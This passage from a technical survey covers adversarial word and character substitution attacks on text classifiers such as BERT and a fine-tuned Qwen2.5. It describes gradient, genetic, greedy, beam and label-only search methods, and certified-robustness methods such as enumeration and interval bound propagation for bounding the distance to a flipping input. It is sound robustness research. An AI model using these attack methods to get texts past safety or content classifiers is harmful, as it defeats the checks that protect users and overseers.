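
The curved example from the earlier sections, with score a² + 2b − 1, shows what can go wrong. At the original input, (1, 2), the score is 4 and the gradient is (2, 2). Suppose the only replacement words are at (−1, 1) and (0, 0.4).

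| Replacement | Estimated change | Estimated score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1) | −6 | −2 | 2 |
| (0, 0.4) | −5.2 | −1.2 | −0.2 |

The estimate ranks the word at (−1, 1), which does not change the prediction, above the word that does. In this example the error equals the square of the change in a, so doubling that change quadruples the error.

*Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024) measured how often the gradient picks the best swap in an attack on document search. Its top choice was the best swap only 9% of the time, but was among the ten best 58% of the time. Attackers therefore use the gradient to shortlist swaps, then run the model on each one. *Imitation Attacks and Defenses* checks the top 50 at each position, and *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) still uses a shortlist of 50.

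The estimated size of the effect can be even less reliable than the ranking. Li, Liu and Gao (2023), in *Make Text Unlearnable*, used word swaps to lower a model's loss. In one case the estimated fall was 0.0012, but the loss fell from 0.4457 to 0.0782, about 300 times as much. Part of this error comes from their formula, which multiplies the gradient by the new word's embedding without subtracting the old word's. This omission doesn't change the ranking of replacements at one position, but it can distort comparisons between positions.

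### Insertions and deletions

People often add or remove letters and words when editing text, but they don't normally add single pixels to an image. HotFlip treats an insertion as a chain of swaps. To turn "past" into "pas!t", it swaps the "t" for "!" and the empty place after it for "t". An insertion near the start of a long word needs more swaps, each with its own estimation error.

The total estimate also tends to grow with the number of swaps N, so HotFlip divides it by √(2N), the length of the whole change in one-hot space. HotFlip chose simple swaps about 80% of the time, but some of that preference may come from this scaling rather than from what the model is most sensitive to.

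Inserting a word also makes distance hard to measure. If "Honestly" is added before "the film is good", a position-by-position comparison finds differences in all five positions, though a reader sees one added word. Embedding distance has a similar problem because texts of different lengths produce lists of embeddings of different lengths. Papernot's attack, Seq2Sick and word-level HotFlip avoid the problem by only replacing words. Any adversarial example they find is still valid if insertions are also allowed, but a proof of robustness to replacements does not cover insertions.

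### Three ways to measure distance

Researchers had no agreed distance for text. Seq2Sick counts changed words, while HotFlip counts changed characters. TextBugger reports four measures:

- edit distance, the smallest number of characters to insert, delete or substitute
- Jaccard similarity, the share of distinct words that the two texts have in common
- the straight-line distance between word vectors
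- the cosine similarity of vectors that represent whole sentences

Each of these misses something. By Jaccard similarity, for instance, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" are identical.

The most important measures in what follows are the number of changed words, the edit distance and the embedding distance. For texts of equal length, the L2 embedding distance is the square root of the sum of the squared distances between embeddings at each position. Suppose each edit below changes a model's prediction. The embedding distances are invented for illustration.

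| Change | Words changed | Character edits | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "moving" to "loving" | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| "film" to "movie" | 1 | 5 | 0.3 |
| "film" to "movie" and "big" to "large" | 2 | 9 | 0.42 |

The closest example by edit distance is the farthest by embedding distance. Each example gives a separate upper bound for each of the three measures. If we know only that a single edit changes the prediction, we cannot conclude that the embedding radius is at most 1, or even at most 1.5.

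Converting between a bound on embedding distance and a bound on the number of changed words requires knowing how far apart the vocabulary's word embeddings are. If the embeddings of any two different words are at least g and at most D apart, changing k words gives an embedding distance between g√k and D√k. With g = 0.5 and D = 2, an example at an embedding distance of 2 could involve up to (2/0.5)² = 16 changed words, which is a useless bound for a short sentence.

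Embedding distances also depend on an arbitrary scale, as logit margins do. Multiplying every embedding by ten and dividing the weights that first act on them by ten makes every distance ten times as large without changing any prediction. Comparing these distances between models with different embeddings can therefore be misleading.

No distance measure for text guarantees that a small change preserves the meaning. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that words with nearby embeddings need not mean similar things. Counting changed words has the same problem, since replacing "good" with "bad" changes only one word. Attackers therefore add rules about meaning and grammar, so a radius for text depends on those rules as well as on the distance measure.

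### Three radii in one distance

Even with a single distance, "the nearest input with a different prediction" can mean three things. Fix an original text x, use embedding distance throughout, and consider only replacements, so that the length stays the same. Call an input flipping if the model classifies it differently from x. Then define:

- r_point, the distance to the nearest flipping point in embedding space, whether or not it stands for a text
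- r_text, the distance to the nearest flipping text made of real words
- r_rules, the distance to the nearest flipping text that also meets the rules on meaning and grammar

As before, "nearest" means the infimum. The three radii always satisfy

r_point ≤ r_text ≤ r_rules.

Every text that meets the rules is a text, and the embeddings of every text form a point. The distances that define r_rules are therefore among those that define r_text, which are among those that define r_point. No distance to a flipping point is smaller than r_point, so no distance to a flipping text is either. This gives r_point ≤ r_text, and the same argument gives r_text ≤ r_rules. If no permitted text is flipping, r_rules is infinite by convention, and the order still holds.

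An upper bound on one radius therefore also bounds the smaller ones, and a lower bound also bounds the larger ones:

| Evidence | r_point | r_text | r_rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flipping point that is not a text | Upper bound | None | None |
| A flipping text that breaks the rules | Upper bound | Upper bound | None |
| A flipping text that meets the rules | Upper bound | Upper bound | Upper bound |
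| A proof for every point within ℓ | Lower bound | Lower bound | Lower bound |
| A proof for every text within ℓ | None | Lower bound | Lower bound |
| A proof for every permitted text within ℓ | None | None | Lower bound |

Running an image attack on embeddings without rounding gives a bound only on r_point. Papernot's attack produces real texts but does not check their meaning or grammar, so in general it bounds r_text. Word-level HotFlip bounds r_rules if the rules are HotFlip's own restrictions.

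*Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (La Malfa, Wu and colleagues, 2020) defines the radius over all points in embedding space, including those that match no meaningful text. Its proofs give lower bounds that cover all these points, while its upper bounds come from real word replacements that pass a grammar filter. Both bounds are valid for r_point, but even a perfect search cannot bring the upper bound below r_rules for that filter.

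### An example with four words

Suppose that a text consists of one word with its embedding at (0, 0), and that the prediction changes when the first coordinate reaches 0.5. The vocabulary has three other words:

| Word | Embedding | Distance from the original | Prediction changes? | Meets the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.4, 0.3) | 0.5 | No | Yes |
| B | (0.9, 1.2) | 1.5 | Yes | No |
| C | (1.6, 1.2) | 2.0 | Yes | Yes |

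A continuous attack finds the point (0.5, 0), so r_point is 0.5. The nearest word that flips the prediction is B, so r_text is 1.5. The rules exclude B, leaving C, so r_rules is 2.0.

The continuous attack's result rounds to A, which is about 0.32 away from it and does not change the prediction. The attack has found the exact value of r_point but no adversarial text. Moving the point farther in the same direction still gives A until the point passes about (1.56, 0). After that, rounding gives C, which does change the prediction. Rounding never gives B, the nearest word that changes it.

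Rounding after every step instead keeps the search at its starting point when the steps are small. The original word is the nearest word to every point between (0, 0) and about (0.31, 0), so rounding undoes any step in that direction shorter than about 0.31.

The restriction used by Sato and colleagues would not help either. Moving 0.625 from the original toward A leads to (0.5, 0.375), where the prediction changes. A person would read this as a swap for A, but the point is past A, and actually swapping in A leaves the prediction unchanged.

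Papernot's sign rule does not distinguish the three words, because both coordinates increase for all of them. HotFlip estimates how much each word changes the score, and its estimates are exact here because the score is linear in this example. In units of the first coordinate, they are 0.4 for A, 0.9 for B and 1.6 for C. HotFlip therefore selects C, which gives an upper bound of 2.0 on all three radii. This bound equals r_rules but is a third higher than r_text, because HotFlip selects the word with the largest effect rather than the nearest word that works.

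A proof that covers every point in embedding space can certify at most 0.5 here, and no permitted text can give an upper bound below 2.0. This fourfold gap would remain even if both the proof and the search were perfect. Narrowing it requires a proof that excludes points that are not words.

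## 2018 to 2026: searching directly over word replacements

From 2018, many attacks on text chose among replacement words instead of moving through embedding space. They ran the model on each changed text and used its actual output, so they didn't depend on linear estimates and rounding couldn't undo their results. In this section, distance is the number or share of words changed, and the radius is the smallest number of permitted changes that alters the prediction.

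*Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) separates a word-replacement attack into a search space and a search algorithm. The search space consists of candidate substitutes for each word and rules on meaning and grammar. A text of W words with T permitted substitutes each has (T + 1)^W − 1 changed versions, because each word can stay as it is or be replaced by one of its T substitutes. For 20 words with ten substitutes each, that is about 7 × 10²⁰. An attacker can test all 200 versions that change one word and all 19,000 that change two, but about 48 million change four.

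### A genetic search

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, used a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidates by combining and altering the best ones. Their attack needs the model's probabilities but no gradients. It changes a word in four steps:

1. Pick a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours in an embedding designed to put synonyms together and antonyms apart. Skip common articles and prepositions.
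2. Take the word's eight nearest neighbours, and drop any that are more than 0.5 away.
3. Keep the four that a language model rates as most likely in that context.
4. Insert the one that gives the wrong class the highest probability.

The attack starts with 60 copies of the text, each with one such change. If none of them changes the prediction, it builds a new population by keeping the best text and creating the others from pairs of parents. It more often picks parents for which the model gives the wrong class a high probability. For each word in a child, it picks one parent's version at random, and then it changes one more word. It repeats this for up to 20 rounds.

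On film reviews cut to 100 words, the attack could change at most 20% of the words. It succeeded 97% of the time and changed 14.7% of the words on average. A greedy version that repeated the four steps on a single text succeeded 52% of the time and changed 19% of the words. On the second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the attack could change up to 25% of the words in a sentence that averaged nine words, and it succeeded on 70% of the pairs. For a nine-word sentence, each success proves that the radius is at most two word replacements.

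Alzantot and colleagues wanted to change as few words as possible, but their algorithm selects texts only by the probability of the wrong class and stops at the first success. It is in effect a fixed-budget attack. Its word counts are valid upper bounds on the minimum number of changes, but the search does not minimize them.

Changing one word repeatedly could also take it far from the original word, since each substitute only has to be close to the word it replaces. The version in *TextAttack* (2020), a software library of text attacks, prevents this by changing each word at most once.

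### Importance ranking and beam search

TextFooler (Jin et al., 2019) ranks the words in a text by how far deleting each one lowers the probability of the correct class. Then, starting with the most important word, it replaces each one with the substitute that lowers this probability most, until the prediction changes.

Plain greedy search instead tries every substitute at every position before each change. For 20 words with ten substitutes each, it may need 2,100 predictions, while TextFooler's method needs at most 220.

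The saving can lead to unnecessary changes. Deleting a word shows how much the model relies on it, but an important word may have only weak substitutes. In Yoo and colleagues' description of the procedure, the attack replaces such a word even if the best substitute makes the correct class more likely. It also never updates the ranking as the text changes.

HotFlip's beam search relied on gradient estimates, but a beam search can also run the model on every candidate. It keeps the b best texts after each round, so it is greedy search when b = 1 and explores several sets of changes when b is larger. Monte Carlo tree search, covered in the next section, also explores several sets of changes.

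### Comparing searches on equal terms

Researchers had often introduced a new search algorithm together with new rules, so nobody could tell which had raised the success rate. Yoo and colleagues kept the candidates and rules the same for every algorithm. These are their results for BERT, a widely used language model, on Yelp reviews, with substitutes from the dictionary database WordNet:

| Search | Success | Predictions per success | Words changed |
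|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 63.2% | 1,480 | 4.8% |
| Beam search, b = 8 | 67.3% | 9,674 | 4.5% |
| TextFooler's ranking | 54.3% | 238 | 9.4% |
| Random word order | 53.9% | 118 | 11.2% |
| Genetic | 62.1% | 8,257 | 6.7% |
| Particle swarm | 74.9% | 28,971 | 9.7% |

The last column covers only texts on which every method succeeded, so its averages are comparable. Since beam search's counts are also upper bounds, TextFooler's ranking overstated the average radius by a factor of at least 2.1. On the short sentences of the entailment task, the factor was about 1.3.

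Particle swarm optimisation, which updates a population of texts by copying changes from the best ones found so far, succeeded most often, but it changed more than twice as many words as beam search. As with images, the method that finds an adversarial example most often does not necessarily find the closest one.

The source of substitute words affected the success rate more than the search method did. On the same reviews, beam search succeeded 42.7% of the time when the substitutes were neighbours in an embedding, and 95.6% when they came from HowNet, another lexical database. With any one source of substitutes, the success rates of the best and worst search methods differed by at most 24 percentage points.

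### When greedy search overstates the radius

Suppose a text has a margin of 1.0 and four words the attacker can replace, A, B, C and D. Replacing A alone lowers the margin by 0.6, and replacing B alone lowers it by 0.5. Replacing both lowers it by only 0.75, because the two replacements remove much of the same evidence. Replacing C or D alone lowers the margin by 0.1, but replacing both lowers it by 1.1. Assume the effects of the two pairs add up.

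| Step | Word replaced | Margin afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1.00 |
| 1 | A | 0.40 |
| 2 | B | 0.25 |
| 3 | C | 0.15 |
| 4 | D | −0.85 |

Greedy search gives a distance of 4. The radius is 2, because C and D together bring the margin to −0.1 and no single replacement lowers it by more than 0.6. Greedy search chooses A first and never tests C and D without A. A beam of two texts keeps only A and B after the first round, so it also misses this pair. A beam of three also keeps C or D, and finds the pair in the second round.

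Restoring original words afterwards can remove unnecessary changes. Restoring A's original word brings the margin to −0.6, and restoring B's as well brings it to −0.1. Restoring C or D would then raise it to 0.9, so the process stops with two changed words. Each test takes one prediction, and the text remains an adversarial example throughout.

Restoration guarantees only that no single remaining replacement can be undone. Suppose the text has three more words, E, F and G, and replacing each one lowers the margin by 0.35 regardless of what else changes. A search that replaced all three would bring the margin to −0.05. Restoring any one of them would raise it to 0.3, so restoration stops at three changes, although replacing only C and D would be enough.

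The result may even contain two replaced words that could both be restored. If the two replacements cancel each other's effects, restoring only one word can bring back the original prediction, while restoring both would not.

### Hardness and the submodular guarantee

Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018) proved in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* that finding the best combination of replacements is NP-hard. Their proof uses the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. For example, with the numbers 3, 5, 8 and 14 and the total 17, four words have these numbers as their embeddings, every substitute has the embedding 0, and the model's score depends on how close the sum of the embeddings is to 17. The best attack keeps the words for 3 and 14, which add up to 17, and replaces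 the other two. An attack that always found the best text quickly would therefore solve every subset-sum problem quickly.

Greedy search comes with a guarantee if word changes have diminishing returns. Let f(S) be the largest increase in the wrong class's score an attacker can achieve by changing only words in the set S. The function f has diminishing returns, or is submodular, if adding a word to a set never increases f more than adding the same word to any subset of that set.

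Suppose the best m words raise the score by R. At any point in a greedy search, adding all m of them would close the remaining gap to R. With diminishing returns, at least one of them would close at least 1/m of the gap on its own, and greedy search picks a word that does at least as well. After m steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/m)^m of R, which is less than 1/e, or about 37%. So greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible increase.

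The guarantee applies to the score reached with m changes, not to the number of changes needed to alter the prediction. In the example with A to D, the first two words that greedy search replaces lower the margin by 0.75, which is 68% of the best two-word result. This exceeds the guaranteed 63%, but the prediction stays the same.

The example isn't submodular, since D lowers the margin by 0.1 alone and by 1.0 after C. But even in a submodular case with the same best pair, the argument would guarantee reductions of only 0.55, 0.83, 0.96 and 1.03 after one to four steps, so success would be guaranteed only after four word replacements, twice the radius.

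Lei and colleagues proved submodularity for two kinds of simplified network:

- a convolutional network, which looks at short windows of words, if the windows do not overlap, the output weights are not negative, and no permitted replacement lowers any filter's response
- a recurrent network whose internal state is a single number, if its weights are positive and its activation function is concave and never decreasing

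The second condition excludes ReLU, which is not concave. The recurrent network attacked in the experiments had 512 hidden units, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

The first theorem holds when each word has only one possible replacement, but it also fails as stated when a word has more than one. Suppose a network has three filters that add 1, 1 and 1.9 to the score when activated. Word 1 has two replacements, one that activates the first two filters and one that activates the third. Replacing word 2 can activate the first filter, and replacing word 3 can activate the second. The best score is 2 with word 1 alone, 2.9 with words 1 and 2, 2.9 with words 1 and 3, and 3.9 with all three. Replacing word 3 therefore adds 0.9 when only word 1 has changed but 1.0 when word 2 has changed too, so the returns increase.

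Lei and colleagues' own attack picks the five words with the largest gradients and tests combinations of their substitutes. With up to 20% of words changed, it succeeded against a convolutional network on 45% of news articles, compared with 28% for greedy search. They attribute part of this advantage to random noise in the network, which can hide the effect of a single replacement.

### Examples that broke their own rules

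Both TextFooler and the genetic attack were meant to preserve meaning. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people to rate their agreement that the changes preserved meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for the genetic attack, both below the minimum of 4 that Morris and colleagues set for a valid example. In one case, TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". A grammar checker found that 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's had more errors than the originals.

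Alzantot and colleagues had reported that volunteers assigned the altered reviews their original sentiment in 92.3% of answers. The two findings are compatible, because a review can remain negative while its details change.

Morris and colleagues then kept TextFooler's search but tightened its rules. They used further human ratings to set higher thresholds for the similarity of words and sentences, and they added the grammar checker. The average ratings for meaning rose to about 4, and the success rates against BERT collapsed:

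| Dataset | Original rules | Stricter rules |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Film-review sentences | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI sentence pairs | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The word-similarity threshold had the largest effect. Without it, success rates rose again to between 53% and 87%, while removing the grammar checker added less than two percentage points.

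An adversarial example that changes the text's meaning does not give an upper bound on the radius when the rules require replacements to preserve meaning. Many of the published counts of replaced words were therefore not valid upper bounds on the radius these attacks were meant to measure, however good the search.

The low success rates under stricter rules don't prove robustness either, because a failed search gives no bound. On the film-review sentences, the genetic algorithm used about 4,400 predictions per text instead of 27, but raised the success rate only from 10.6% to 12.0%. These sentences average about 20 words, and TextFooler's ranking takes roughly one prediction per word. Ranking therefore used roughly 20 of the 27 predictions, so few substitutes can have passed the stricter rules. Testing every permitted text might often be feasible, and would give the exact radius.

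### Attacks that see only the label

All the searches so far need to know how a change affects the model's probabilities. If a model returns only its predicted class, every change looks equally useless until the prediction flips. The attack in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) therefore works backwards from a successful example, as the Boundary Attack does on images:

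1. Choose 30% of the positions at random, and replace the words there with random synonyms, one after another, until the prediction changes.
2. For each changed word, test whether the new prediction survives when that word alone goes back to the original.
3. Restore the words that pass this test one at a time, in an order based on how similar each makes the text to the original. Stop when the old prediction returns.

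A genetic algorithm then improves the result. Step 3 stops at the first failure and may leave replacements that could still be undone, so it does not provide even the limited guarantee described above.

TextHoaxer (2022) and HQA-Attack (2024) start in the same way but reduce the change differently. According to *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), TextHoaxer uses the returned labels to estimate a direction in embedding space for each position, then uses that direction to pick a substitute. HQA-Attack works through the positions by importance. At each one, it uses a single intermediate synonym to find a promising direction, so it doesn't have to test every synonym.

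Guo and colleagues argue that such methods settle positions one at a time and cannot revisit earlier choices. Their attack, LBA, repeatedly proposes a random synonym at one of the changed positions. It tests the proposal with a probability that depends on how often changes at that position have appeared in successful examples and on a quality score, in which the reduction in changed words has half the weight. After each success, LBA tries to restore original words.

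They compared the methods on Yelp reviews that averaged 152 words, with BERT as the target. The table shows the share of words changed:

| Attack | 200 queries | 400 queries | 600 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic, label only | 34.2% | 25.3% | 20.2% |
| TextHoaxer | 17.2% | 13.7% | 11.3% |
| HQA-Attack | 23.7% | 16.7% | 12.9% |
| LBA | 8.2% | 7.3% | 6.6% |

All four attacks used the same starting procedure and succeeded on 97% of the reviews with 200 queries, so their averages are comparable. HQA-Attack changed about 36 words per review on average, and LBA changed about 12. HQA-Attack's average upper bound was therefore at least 2.9 times the average true minimum.

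LBA can also miss close examples, because it revisits only the positions that the random start changed. If the start leaves C unchanged in the earlier example, LBA cannot find the pair C and D.

Some of LBA's examples may also have changed sentiment. Volunteers gave the original label to its versions of film-review sentences only 70.4% of the time, compared with 90.6% for longer reviews. If the sentiment did change, the model's new prediction may be right.

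### Starting from the original text, and combining attacks

*PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the original text instead. It looks for a small group of words, called a pivot set. If these words stay, the prediction should rarely change when the others are altered at random. The attack builds the set one word at a time, using a bandit algorithm that spends most queries on the candidates that are hardest to tell apart. Then it replaces the words in the set with synonyms.

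Replacing the words in a pivot set may not change the prediction, even though those words are enough to maintain it. If a review contains both "great" and "superb", either word may be enough to keep the prediction favourable. The pivot set could then be "great" alone, and replacing that word would not change the prediction while "superb" remains.

With 100 queries per text, PivotAttack succeeded on 9.7% of Yelp reviews against BERT and changed 1.0% of the words in its successful examples. TextHoaxer succeeded on 5.8% and changed 3.4%. These success rates are far below the 97% in LBA's test, probably mostly because PivotAttack rejects texts with too many changed words, while LBA's test had no such limit. A high success rate therefore gives little information about the radius unless the attack also limits the number of changes.

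In *OASIS*, Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026) combined existing attacks because different attacks succeed on different texts. They used an evolutionary search on 100 film-review sentences to choose the sequence, which was HQA-Attack, then VIWHard, then TextHacker. Each attack starts from the original text with the remaining queries. An example counts only if it changes at most 10% of the words and passes a similarity test.

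These are the results of both studies on Yelp reviews for versions of Qwen2.5, an open-weight language model, that had received extra training on the task:

| Queries | Attack | Success | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | TextHoaxer | 3.2% | 2.5% |
| 100 | PivotAttack | 3.9% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | TextHoaxer | 42.4% | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | HQA-Attack | 61.3% | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | OASIS | 64.2% | 4.7% |

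The query budget probably explains much of the difference between TextHoaxer's two success rates, though the set-ups may have differed in other ways. The shares of changed words in this table cover different sets of texts, so a lower share may only mean that an attack succeeded on easier texts.

OASIS's advantage over HQA-Attack is small, and another of Chen and colleagues' results suggests that such differences are unreliable. They tested the three strongest single attacks in sequence, starting with HQA-Attack. On questions from Yahoo, the sequence succeeded 49.5% of the time and HQA-Attack alone 55.8%, even though adding attacks after the first one fails should never lower the success rate.

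OASIS also stops at the first acceptable example. To get the tightest upper bound, an evaluator would run all three attacks on each text and keep the example with the fewest changes.

### Changing single characters

Attackers can search over changes to individual characters in a similar way, measuring distortion by edit distance. Synonym rules matter less here because readers can often correct a misspelling. Morris and colleagues note that such changes preserve meaning only as long as readers can correct them.

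Allowing insertions and deletions as well as substitutions roughly doubles the number of possible single edits, to about 28,000 for a 200-character text with an alphabet of 70. Charmer, an attack that Abad Rocamora and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids testing all of them. It treats the gaps between characters as positions too, so one procedure covers all three kinds of edit. It first tests one change at each position to find the most sensitive ones. It then tries every character at those positions, keeps the best edit and repeats. With a shortlist of 20 positions, the 200-character text would need about 1,800 predictions per round.

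Like other greedy searches, Charmer can miss two edits that work only together. The number of edits it makes can also exceed the edit distance between the original and final texts, for example if a later edit changes the same character again. Measuring that distance directly avoids the overcount.

In an example from Morris and colleagues, changing "film" to "films" altered BERT's prediction for the sentence "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd." This edit changes one word and adds one character. No smaller change is possible by either count, so the upper bound equals the true radius whether distance is measured in words or characters.

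## From 2019: measuring how loose the bounds are on text

In one respect text is easier to test than images: an evaluator can often run the model on every permitted text within a few changes of the original. The previous section's text of 20 words with ten substitutes each has far too many versions to test them all, but only

1 + 200 + 19,000 + 1,140,000 = 1,159,201

of them have at most three changes, counting the original. If every text with one or two changes keeps the original prediction, the radius is at least three. If one text with three changes gets a different prediction, the radius is at most three, so it is exactly three.

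Enumeration needs no gradients and works with any model structure. Even if it has to stop early, it can narrow the range of possible radii. If it rules out adversarial examples with one or two changes, and a search has found one with five, the radius is three, four or five. But the number of inputs to check rises steeply with each further change.

### Exhaustive search against HotFlip

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, used enumeration to check HotFlip, the gradient attack on characters and words. They tested small networks with a single convolutional layer on film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) and on news articles from AG News. The attacker could replace words with synonyms of the same part of speech, or characters with their neighbours on an American keyboard. These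 rules keep the number of texts manageable. The table gives the largest number for any test text:

| Task | One change | Up to two | Up to three |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, words | 49 | 674 | 5,136 |
| SST, characters | 206 | 21,116 | 1,436,026 |
| AG News, characters | 722 | 260,282 | Too many to test |

Huang and colleagues then compared accuracy under HotFlip with exact robust accuracy, allowing three changes on SST and two on AG News. Adversarial training here means training on examples generated by HotFlip. Verifiable training, explained below, makes a network's robustness easier to prove.

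| Task | Training | No attack | HotFlip | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, characters | Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| SST, characters | Adversarial | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| SST, characters | Verifiable | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| SST, words | Ordinary | 84.8% | 71.3% | 69.8% |
| SST, words | Adversarial | 85.0% | 76.8% | 74.6% |
| SST, words | Verifiable | 81.7% | 77.2% | 76.5% |
| AG News, characters | Ordinary | 89.5% | 75.4% | 65.1% |
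| AG News, characters | Adversarial | 90.5% | 85.5% | 81.6% |
| AG News, characters | Verifiable | 87.6% | 87.1% | 87.1% |

For the adversarially trained character model on SST, HotFlip overestimated robust accuracy by 49 percentage points. About two thirds of the sentences on which HotFlip failed had an adversarial example within three typos. For the other two adversarially trained models, the share was 3% to 5%.

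Huang and colleagues point to the size of the search space. HotFlip had up to 1.4 million texts to choose from on SST characters, but only about 5,000 on SST words. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the attack missed nothing on the verifiably trained model in the same space of 1.4 million. Adversarial training probably contributed too, since it widened the gap on SST characters from 26 points to 49. This suggests that the model learned to resist the typos HotFlip tends to choose but stayed vulnerable to others. AG News texts are also much longer, so two typos alter a far smaller share of the input than three typos do in a short SST sentence.

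Some of the missed examples were only one typo away from the original text. Changing "seen" to "sern" in "you've seen them a million times" altered a prediction, as did changing "your" to "tour" in another sentence. In each case, testing at most 206 texts would have found the typo and shown that the radius is one.

HotFlip also ranked the SST character models incorrectly. It put adversarial training slightly ahead of verifiable training, 74.9% to 73.1%, but the exact figures are 25.8% for adversarial training and 73.1% for verifiable training.

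### A region that contains every changed sentence

To avoid running the model on up to 1.4 million texts per sentence, Huang and colleagues also used interval bound propagation, which computes a lower and an upper limit for every value in the network. The lower limit of a weighted sum comes from the lower limits of the inputs with positive weights and the upper limits of those with negative weights. A ReLU replaces any negative limit with zero. If the limits on the logits guarantee that the original class keeps the highest logit, no permitted text changes the prediction.

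The method needs a starting region that contains the embeddings of all permitted texts. The smallest box around every text with up to three changes is far too large. It limits each position separately, so it also contains texts in which every word has changed. Huang and colleagues use a simplex instead. One corner is the original sentence x. For each possible substitution, which changes the embeddings by some v, there is another corner at x + 3v. A sentence with three substitutions is the average of three such corners:

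x + v₁ + v₂ + v₃ = ⅓[(x + 3v₁) + (x + 3v₂) + (x + 3v₃)].

It therefore lies inside the simplex, and so do sentences with fewer substitutions.

Suppose a text has ten words. Each word has an embedding of 1 and one substitute with an embedding of 0, and the score is the sum of the embeddings minus 6.5. The score is 3.5 for the original, 0.5 after three substitutions and −0.5 after four, so the radius is four. A box lets all ten embeddings fall to 0, which gives a score of −6.5, so it can't prove that three changes are safe. In the simplex for three changes, each corner other than the original has nine embeddings of 1 and one of −2, for a score of 0.5. All 11 corners have positive scores, which proves that all 176 texts with up to three changes are safe.

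The result is exact because the score is linear. In a network with several layers, interval arithmetic ignores how values depend on each other. If two units both copy an input that lies between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic allows anything from −1 to 1. Such errors accumulate, and Huang and colleagues found the bounds very loose on networks that had not been trained for them.

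Verifiable training adds a second loss, computed as if the correct class had its lowest possible logit and every other class its highest. This pushes the network towards weights that keep the intervals narrow. On SST characters, it lowered ordinary accuracy by 5.6 points compared with ordinary training, but raised exact robust accuracy from 10.3% to 73.1%.

The embeddings also matter, because synonyms that lie far apart make the simplex large. When Huang and colleagues repeated the word experiments with counter-fitted embeddings, which pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart, the proofs covered up to 33.2% more examples.

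### When every word can change

Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, let the attacker replace every word at once. Under their rules, the median IMDB film review has 10³¹ permitted versions and the maximum is 10²⁷¹, far too many to enumerate. They also used intervals, but started from a box around the embeddings of each word's substitutes. A box suits this problem because each position can change independently. The network also learns to transform the embeddings so that the substitutes fill their boxes more evenly.

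Jia and colleagues took their substitutes from the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues but had to change its rules. In that attack, each replacement affects which replacements are allowed next, so the set of reachable texts is hard to define. A proof must cover a definite set, so Jia and colleagues fixed each word's list of substitutes in advance. When the proof succeeds, no permitted text is an adversarial example, and the radius is infinite by the convention used earlier.

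On IMDB, accuracy under attack was 8% after ordinary training, 35% after training on randomly altered texts and 75% after training to minimise the interval bound. On SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the figures were 41%, 71% and 75%. These percentages come from an attack, so they are upper bounds on robust accuracy. Jia and colleagues say the proofs cover a large fraction of the test examples.

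*Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) criticises interval bounds as too conservative and instead limits how strongly the output responds to changes in the input. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, also limit the second derivatives, which measure how fast the gradient changes. The gradient can change a lot between one word and another, so their bound on the effect of a swap has both a linear and a quadratic term. Training networks to keep both terms small improved certified robust accuracy by up to 23.4% over earlier methods.

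### Two bounds in embedding distance

La Malfa and colleagues put an upper and a lower bound on r_point, the distance to the nearest point in embedding space with a different prediction. For the upper bound they used Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play board games. Each branch of the tree is a set of positions to change, with one position at the first level, two at the second, and so on. The search repeats four steps:

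1. Select a branch with a high value of Q/N + α√(2 ln N′/N). Here Q measures how far replacements on that branch have lowered the model's confidence, N is the number of visits to the branch, and N′ is the number of visits to its parent. The second term favours branches that the search has rarely visited.
2. Extend the branch with one more position.
3. Try 1,000 random replacements there, drawn from the nearest words in embedding space, and record any that change the prediction.
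4. Update Q and N along the path back to the root.

For Q, La Malfa and colleagues use the largest drop in confidence, because an average over 1,000 trials could hide the one replacement that works. They then filter out ungrammatical replacements. They argue that the search is guaranteed to find an adversarial text if one exists, but the guarantee holds only as the number of trials goes to infinity.

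The lower bounds come from CNN-Cert for convolutional networks and POPQORN for recurrent ones. Like Fast-Lin, both tools enclose each nonlinear step between linear limits. The table shows averages for changes to a single word, as a fraction of the embedding space's diameter. For embeddings of 50 numbers, each scaled to between 0 and 1, the diameter is √50, or about 7.07. GloVe is a widely used set of embeddings based on which words occur together, while the Keras embeddings were learned along with the task.

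| Dataset and embedding | Lower bound | Published upper bound | Words with a successful swap | Average distance of successful swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, Keras | 0.055 | 0.986 | 1.4% | 0.058 |
| IMDB, GloVe | 0.018 | 0.951 | 5.1% | 0.055 |
| AG News, GloVe | 0.005 | 0.898 | 10.8% | 0.062 |
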